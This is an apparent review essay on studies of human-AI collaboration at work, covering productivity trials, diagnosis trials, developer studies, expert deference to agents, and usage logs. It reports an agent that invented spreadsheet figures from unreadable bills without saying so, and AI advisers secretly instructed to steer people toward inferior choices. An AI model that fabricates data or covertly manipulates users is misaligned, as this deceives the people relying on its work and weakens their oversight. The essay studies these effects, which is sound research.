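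Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced workers improved in both speed and quality, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The study shows that the assistant made workers more productive, but it doesn't show how many of the chats the assistant could have handled alone.

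*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One experiment had 18 tasks, such as proposing and marketing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more of them than those without it, worked 25 per cent faster, and produced work that graders rated over 40 per cent higher. In another experiment, consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers chose this problem because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

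Both tasks were ordinary consulting work, and a consultant could not easily have told which one the AI would get wrong. In the brand task, the condition that the human can catch the AI's errors did not hold for many of the consultants. This experiment also had no AI-alone arm, so the large gains on the 18 tasks could have come from consultants and GPT-4 complementing each other or from consultants passing on GPT-4's work.

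In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians with GPT-4, physicians without it, and GPT-4 alone. In late 2023, they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

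The comparison was not quite equal, although the result became a well-known example of people wasting a machine's ability. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own, and some had never used it before. Clinicians had also interviewed and examined the patients and summarised the findings, so even GPT-4 "alone" depended on human work. Goh and colleagues suggested that training in prompting might help. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial tested none of these.

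### Later medical trials

GPT-4 helped more in a second trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians worked on five cases about managing patients' care rather than diagnosing them. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. The model therefore helped with management and made little difference to diagnosis, although the trials also differed in their cases and scoring.

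In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues responded to the disappointing diagnostic trial by customising GPT-4 to collaborate with clinicians and testing two ways of working with it. Clinicians scored 85 per cent with one and 82 per cent with the other, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. With the better design, clinicians gained much of the benefit that physicians had missed in the earlier trial, but they still did not outperform the AI alone.

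*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases. Ninety-seven participants, most of them kidney specialists, listed up to three possible diagnoses for each case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

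| Trial | Human alone | Human with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first two rows give scores for reasoning, and the third gives the share of cases in which the list included the right diagnosis, so figures can be compared only within a row. In the kidney trial, AI help closed about half the gap between the doctors and the AI working alone.

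These doctors lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice from GPT-5 than by following bad advice. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these when revising and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a mistaken suggestion.

Before seeing any suggestions, doctors in the trial's AI group were right in only 25 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent in the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. The comparison between groups is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the rise within the AI group. The control group also had no competing reference sources, which may have made GPT-5 look more useful than it would be in a hospital.

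Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors, to use the electronic record system with or without advice from GPT-4o. The software checked each entry automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

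Among about 9,300 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of those whose clinician had AI and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI but was not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

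An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had shown a red signal. The panel rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. In the panel's view, 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it cannot show what would have happened if the software had made the decisions.

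### Programmers who thought they were faster

Early experiments on programming found large gains. In one, programmers with AI took 56 per cent less time to build a simple web server. But the models' training data probably included many such programs, and the task requires no knowledge of an existing project. Studies of real programming work often counted lines of code or completed changes, but these counts can rise because AI writes longer code or because people divide the same work into smaller pieces.

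Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer had defined a task, the researchers randomly assigned it to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

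The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that several factors contributed to the result, including the developers' deep familiarity with the code and their unwritten knowledge of it, which the AI lacked. The developers had the context that the co-pilot model requires of them, but explaining it to the AI or correcting the AI's output could take longer than doing the work themselves. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other programmers or later models.

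METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that both groups took less time on tasks with AI, though both confidence intervals included zero. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

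METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Others declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran agents also found it hard to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

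In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast, or cut the time per task by two-thirds. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the developers who had misjudged their own speed in 2025. Current tools may well save programmers a lot of time, but self-reports are weak evidence of how much.

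### Does augmentation speed people up and automation slow them down?

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers to do 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data or designing a logo, with three people on each task. They recorded every mouse click and key press and compared the steps with those of AI agents given the same work. The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter used AI. Those who used it for a single step, which Wang and colleagues call augmentation, worked 24.3 per cent faster than people without AI. Those who relied on it for the whole task, which they call automation, worked 17.7 per cent slower.

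The study can't show that the way freelancers used AI caused the differences in speed, because they chose whether and how to use it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that those who handed over whole tasks tended to have less expertise. Someone who barely knows how to use a spreadsheet may ask AI to do the entire analysis but would have been slow without it too, while skilled people, who would have been fast anyway, may be more likely to use AI for one well-chosen step.

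The groups are also very small. The comparison covers a quarter of the 48 people, or 12, and Wang and colleagues classified three-quarters of those as using AI for augmentation. That leaves about nine people in one group and three in the other, spread over different tasks. One unusually slow person could account for the whole slowdown. To test the rule, researchers would have to assign people at random to work without AI, use it for one step, or delegate the entire task. METR's first trial suggests that the rule is not general, since the developers who took part were free to use AI only where they thought it would help and still took longer.

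The recordings are better evidence of how the work changed. People who delegated whole tasks spent less time building things and more time reading, checking and debugging the AI's output. The agents took 88 per cent less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully, but they succeeded much less often and sometimes made up data. In one task, an agent could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Anyone responsible for the spreadsheet would have had to check it against the bills to find the problem, which could easily have taken more time than the agent saved.

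### Who gains most

In the customer-support study, beginners gained the most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern among consultants using GPT-4, where those who had scored below average on an initial test improved on their own scores by 43 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the others. GPT-4 may not account for all of that gap, because some people score badly on a first test through bad luck and would improve on the second anyway.

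Medical trials have not found a clear difference in how much AI helps doctors with more or less experience. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, the estimated benefit was 3 percentage points for residents and half a point for fully trained physicians, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, though their trial was too small to rule one out. A later analysis of the radiology data found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted how much AI would help.

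In both meta-analyses, AI improved people's performance most when it was better than they were, which suggests that the gap between person and machine is a better guide to who benefits than experience is. Beginners gain when a system has learned what experts know, as the customer support system had from past chats. The AI had less to offer METR's developers, who knew far more about their projects than it did. If a system is better than experts as well as beginners, as GPT-5 was on the kidney cases, both groups can gain.

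This pattern does not make beginners good partners for AI, because the people who improve most over working alone may also add the least to what the AI can do alone. In the hotel-review experiment, people were 14 percentage points more accurate with AI than without it, but the pair was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

### How quickly the results age

Trials take much longer to publish than companies take to release new models. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in late 2023 and published their results in October 2024. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025 and was published almost a year later. Agweyu and colleagues describe its results as a benchmark for their time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. The most recent model in the medical trials described here is GPT-5. When Vaccaro and colleagues updated their meta-analysis in October 2026, they used an agent running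 on GPT-6 Astra to read the papers.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. METR's estimate changed from a 19 per cent slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year, and an AI-alone score applies only to the version tested. The finding that people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately, has held through several generations of models. It depends partly on how people weigh advice, which a new model does not automatically change.

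The human-alone arm is also becoming harder to fill. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or a return to fixed tasks that researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, so that they couldn't hold back particular tasks. But developers who refuse to do half their work without AI are unlikely to agree to do all of it without AI.

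## Experiments on whether people keep their own judgement and skill

Developers who refuse to work without AI may only want to avoid slow work, but they may also have come to rely on its judgement or lost some of their ability to work without it. Trials of speed and accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measure the finished work. Other researchers have studied the people responsible for the work, to find out how much of the judgement was their own and what they can still do without AI.

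### An agent with a randomly chosen opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic develops the AI model Claude, so it was studying its own product. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the participants were 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, which means working out from data what effect something had. They used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs.

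The analysts assessed an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. About 40 per cent of the members had signed up. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and to stop it otherwise, but it had not defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four decisions before making a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two defensible options for each decision.

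| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method | Compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed | Compare farms' levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
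| Recommendation | Extend the service | Stop it |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. The threshold was 3 to 4 per cent, so these choices could decide whether the service passed.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, without the analysts' knowledge. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), published by the German technology site KIberblick, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Neither option was wrong, so the researchers could not count errors, but they could count how often the analysts chose the option selected by the coin flip.

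On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance if the agent had no influence. On average, they chose an option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent when it favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin toss that assigned the agent's side determined 72 of every 100 decisions. The other 28 would have been the same whichever side the agent took, and half of those matched its side by chance.

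Many analysts may have had no opinion to give up. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

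### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned.

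Some of the other 85 per cent may still have been aware of its influence. The researchers had asked for reasons, and a person can give a good reason without saying where they learned it. But the answers do show that a written justification is poor evidence of independent thought, because the same analyst would probably have written an equally sensible one for the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

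People also misjudge such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents' valuations moved towards those prices as much as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

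### The final recommendation

The coin flip for the recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's opinion made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The agent's opinion also seemed to make analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, though this was even less certain (p = 0.110). The trial was less able to detect an effect on recommendations because each analyst made only one, compared with four analytical decisions.

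The agent could also influence the recommendation through the analysis. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice of measure, method, farms and weighting may calculate a gain above the threshold and then recommend extending the service without further persuasion. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that they could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or stop the service from the agent's assigned preferences, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that reserving the final decision for a person gives little protection if the agent has shaped the earlier steps.

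### The analysts who chose not to use AI

The same trial gives some evidence that the agent improved the work. Anthropic recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. Those shares correspond to 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

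A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 11 people in one group, but the agent may not have caused all of it. The analysts chose their own group, and those who turned down AI may have been less used to modern tools or more willing to spend time on an unusual approach.

If the agent did prevent most of the flaws, the analysts got sounder calculations but gave up much of their say over what to calculate. That would help a board that only needed working code, but a board that hired an analyst for her independent view of the service would get a well-executed analysis based on a view chosen by coin toss.

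### How this differs from automation bias

Researchers usually study automation bias with tasks that have a right answer, so they can count how often people accept a machine's mistakes. In one study that The Transmitter cites, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible tumours. With the software, the six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the hard-to-see cancers. *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (2024) reports on 76 software engineers who took a programming exam with and without Google's Bard chatbot. They showed signs of complacency and relied on Bard more as the exam went on, although it helped novices with open-ended problems.

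Herdağdelen and colleagues measured deferral, which means letting the AI's preference settle a decision, whether or not the person notices. Suppose an insurance policy excludes flood damage, but an AI agent drafts a decision to pay for it. An examiner who approves the draft shows automation bias, and anyone who reads the policy can prove her wrong. Now suppose the policy covers "sudden" leaks, and a pipe dripped for two days before the ceiling fell in. Competent examiners could decide either way. If she would have paid the claim on her own but refuses it because the AI's draft refuses it, she has deferred, and nobody who checks the file will find a mistake.

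The effect appears only across many files. Suppose 1,000 claims are this close, and examiners working alone would refuse half of them. If an agent always leaned towards refusal and examiners followed it as often as the analysts did, they would refuse 860, which is 360 more, and none of those refusals could be shown to be an error.

AI agents have consistent preferences of their own. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. This worries the researchers because many teams now use the same model. If ten teams analyse the same data with the same agent and agree, a board may treat their results as ten independent confirmations, even though most of the agreement came from one set of defaults. That would be correlation neglect across a whole field, and the researchers include AI safety research among the fields at risk.

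### How far the result goes

KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan before a study begins stops researchers from choosing the most striking analysis after seeing the results. The late registration is a weakness, but the choice of analysis could hardly have produced a 72-point effect.

The artificial setting is a more serious limitation. The agent was instructed to take a side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, whereas an ordinary agent may present both. There was only one task, with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years' professional experience in data analysis. An agricultural economist who had worked with yield per hectare for years might have been harder to persuade.

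The trial also cannot show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it, though the report to the cooperative's board would be the same either way. Going along would have been sensible for an analyst who found both options acceptable and had no stake in the invented cooperative. A follow-up could test this by giving the same analysts a similar problem a week later without the agent. Those it had persuaded should make the same choices again, while those who had gone along might not.

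### Advisers with a hidden aim

Anthropic's agent had no incentive to favour either option, and neither was worse. An adviser whose aims conflict with the user's could do more harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) warned that AI systems may exploit users' cognitive biases. PNAS published their experiment, *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, in September 2026.

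Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary by Azra Bihorac, describes the experiment. The 233 participants considered everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. The researchers wrote four options for each choice so that one was best. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. The second was secretly instructed to promote a particular inferior option. It scored 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 if they chose another inferior option and none if they chose the best one. The third had the same aim and a set of known persuasion tactics.

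The two steering advisers multiplied the odds that a person would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. For example, multiplying the odds by six would raise a 20 per cent chance of preferring it to 60 per cent. The largest measured shifts were 38 percentage points for financial choices and 20 for emotional ones. The persuasion tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants still called the steering advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of choice. For the neutral adviser, 87 per cent did so for emotional choices and 98 per cent for financial ones. Some participants said, without prompting, that the adviser might have ulterior motives. Even so, an employer that asks staff whether an AI tool is helpful would learn little about whether it serves their interests.

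The choices were hypothetical, and participants who paid with their own money might have been more careful. The researchers also gave the advisers each person's personality profile, an advantage that many office tools lack. Unlike the analysts, the participants were not doing professional work, so the experiment does not show how often an expert would fall for such advice in her own field.

Warning people about biased AI suggestions may not protect their judgement. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while biased software suggested how to continue. Their opinions moved towards the software's bias without their noticing, and warning them beforehand did not prevent the shift.

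### Finished work that its author cannot explain

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied whether professionals who defer to AI on judgement calls still understand the resulting work. They asked 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company to think aloud as they worked with an AI agent for 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company had used this task to assess job applicants, who had several days and could not use AI.

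The data did not record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions. They had to invent a stand-in, such as counting people as likely leavers if their working hours had dropped sharply. Left to itself, the agent tended to build this stand-in from certain columns of the data and then use the same columns to predict it. This mistake, which data scientists call label leakage, can produce a model that is right 90 per cent of the time or more but has learned only the rule that the agent made up.

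Fifteen participants built a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed, although 4 of them were experts by the study's measure. The two participants who showed awareness of the problem were both data scientists.

Ma and colleagues scored how much of the required work each person had completed, and then asked how their model worked. People who delegated more of the work completed more of it but understood their model less well. The seven participants with the best understanding had completed 30 per cent of the work on average, while the other eleven who could be scored had completed 76 per cent. One designer got a complete result by sending the agent two prompts, but could not answer any of the questions about it. One data scientist answered all the questions but had completed an eighth of the work.

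Experts averaged 51 per cent on the questions and novices 22 per cent, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result. A designer who did read through the agent's output still said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

People also misjudged how much they were delegating. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved during the session than they had said beforehand they usually were, though some may have behaved differently because the task was unfamiliar. Those who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, which were no better than other people's.

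These results come from one company and one short task, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies. The time limit probably exaggerated the conflict between finishing and understanding, since someone with three days could do both. The study also had no comparison group without AI. A separate exercise suggests that AI was not the only problem and that checking a claim against its evidence is hard even without it. Participants worked without AI on a notebook that contained planted errors, and more than half caught most of the errors visible in the text itself. But nobody noticed that the text failed to say the correlations were practically zero, which they could have found by comparing the text with the numbers above it.

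### Undervaluing an explanation

A reviewer who has information the AI lacks can use that information best if she also knows why the AI reached its conclusion. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes two experiments by the economist Alex Chan on whether people want such explanations.

In one experiment, participants evaluated a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. The borrower had not worked for two years, and participants could pay to learn whether this gap was the reason for the label. After saying how much they would pay, they learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate, which does not suggest risk.

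The free information makes the explanation more valuable. Suppose the gap causes half of such labels. A participant who assumes that the borrower was dismissed will probably accept the label whatever the explanation is, so she has little reason to buy the explanation. Once she knows about the certificate, the explanation can change her decision, because she should disregard the label if it came from the gap but take it seriously if it came from something else, such as unpaid debts.

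The participants drew the opposite conclusion, and the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. They seem to have treated the two pieces of information as substitutes, as if knowing about the certificate left them less to find out. When Chan guided them through the reasoning, which they had not worked out on their own, the amount rose by 23.7 per cent.

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had both pieces of information but combined them badly, whereas Chan's participants did not see why they needed the second piece. An examiner who knows why a claimant reported a leak late could make the same mistake as Chan's participants, and think she no longer needs to ask whether the system flagged the claim because of the delay.

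People may also choose to avoid an explanation. In Chan's other experiment, participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. About 80 per cent chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the reasons for them. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were especially likely to avoid the reasons when the reasons might involve race or gender. This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. The way an employer pays its staff can therefore discourage them from reading the explanations it provides.

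### Learning a new skill with AI

A person who can check an AI system's work today may lose that ability, and a beginner may never acquire it. Anthropic tested the second possibility in a trial published in January 2026. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

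The engineers with AI scored 50 per cent on average, and those without it scored 67 per cent. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to supervise an AI system. Engineers without AI had run into more errors as they worked, and Anthropic thinks they learned from fixing those errors.

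The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
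| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. But the engineers chose how to use AI, as did the freelancers whom Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded. Those who asked good questions may therefore just have been better programmers, and the highest score comes from only two people.

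The main comparison is more reliable because the assignment was random, but it covers little more than an hour. A quiz straight after the task may not predict what someone knows a year later, and the engineers who learned least might catch up when they next used Trio. Anthropic told everyone about the quiz but also encouraged them, as many employers do, to work as fast as possible, which may have led people with AI to skip the learning. The trial also could not show whether help from an AI system is worse for learning than help from a colleague who supplies the answer.

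Some workers do learn from AI. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, technical faults sometimes took the assistant offline. During these outages, workers who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Its suggestions had given them good examples to learn from, which an agent that completes a task out of the user's sight does not provide.

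### Losing a skill already learned

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. They measured the share of examinations without the software in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

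In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made them less focused and less motivated when they worked without it.

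The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. After AI arrived, the date of an examination determined at random whether the doctor used it. This makes the later examinations with and without AI comparable with each other, but not with the earlier ones. The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment for age and sex did not capture. The doctors were also busier, since the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may miss more.

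Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of the later examinations with AI, which is also below the rate before AI. Software that marks growths should have raised the rate if nothing else had changed. Either the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that the software could not make up for it, or something else, such as healthier patients, had lowered the rate in later examinations both with and without AI.

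Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised thousands of times. The doctors may have kept the skill but changed their habits, for example by waiting for a marker to appear on the screen. A habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way. To separate the effect of AI from the other explanations, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to use it for several months while others work without it, then test all of them without it on the same recorded examinations.

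### Which ability each experiment tests

These experiments test different human abilities, and they correspond to different conditions of the co-pilot model.

| Experiment | Ability it tests | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Herdağdelen and colleagues, analysts | Reaching one's own view when several answers are defensible | Independence |
| Sabour and colleagues, hidden aims | Resisting an adviser whose aims conflict with one's own | Independence |
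| Ma and colleagues, thinking aloud | Understanding an agent's work and finding its flaws | Checking |
| Chan, paid explanations | Seeing which of the AI's reasons one's own knowledge bears on | Context |
| Anthropic, 52 engineers | Learning a skill while AI does part of the work | Skill |
| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | Keeping a skill after working with AI | Skill |

Someone can have one of these abilities without another. The analysts who used an agent mostly produced sound analyses and remembered what they had decided, yet the coin toss determined most of their decisions. Planting faulty drafts in an examiner's queue would therefore test only whether she catches errors. Her employer would have to vary the agent's opinion at random to find out whether she still forms her own view of borderline claims. It would also have to give her some files without a draft to find out whether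 she could manage without the agent.

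## Records and surveys: how work is divided and what happens to jobs

An employer can run such tests on its own staff, but the results would not show how people in other companies and occupations divide their work with AI. To study that, researchers use logs of what people ask AI to do, surveys of workers, and payroll records. AI companies hold most of the logs and also sell the tools, so it matters who publishes a figure and what they gain from it.

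### How the Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) studied a million conversations from free and individual paid accounts in December 2024 and January 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and looked only at the totals themselves. Claude matched each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 work tasks on a US government list and sorted it into one of five patterns.

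| Pattern | Counted as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | A user asks Claude to format a document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | A user asks Claude to fix a program and reports each new error message |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | A user asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | A user asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | A user has written a database query and asks Claude to check it |

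Handa and colleagues counted 57 per cent of the conversations as augmentation and 43 per cent as automation. Later editions leave some conversations unclassified, which changes these first figures slightly. In September 2025, Anthropic began including business customers who use its application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude without anyone typing into a chat window. The next edition (Anthropic, 2026) came out in January and covered November 2025.

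| Month of data | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Directive requests in chat | Automation in business API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | Not measured |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | About 75% |

When automation overtook augmentation in August, Anthropic suggested that users were becoming more willing to trust Claude with whole tasks. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic thought that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, might have encouraged people to collaborate more. But it had also switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, and different models can classify the same conversation differently. Anthropic had found that such effects were modest, but augmentation had risen by only 5 percentage points, so the switch may explain some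 of the rise.

By February 2026, augmentation had reached 53 per cent of chats, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations since November, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use had risen from 35 to 42 per cent as more casual users signed up. After a year, the split in chat was close to where it had started, and changes in who was using Claude and for what probably caused some of the movement in between.

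The business figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic could analyse only single API requests and replies, with nothing to link them into a conversation. If an insurer's software sends Claude 1,000 claims files and an examiner reads every result, the log still contains 1,000 requests that look fully automated. In February 2026, automation in the API fell sharply while augmentation rose only slightly, so the share that fitted neither group must have grown. Programming work was moving to the API at the time through Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests, so the fall in automation does not show that companies had put people back in charge.

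In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) focused on other measures because many sessions had become long agentic tasks, and chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. When people wrote a blog post or article with Claude in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

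### What the labels leave out

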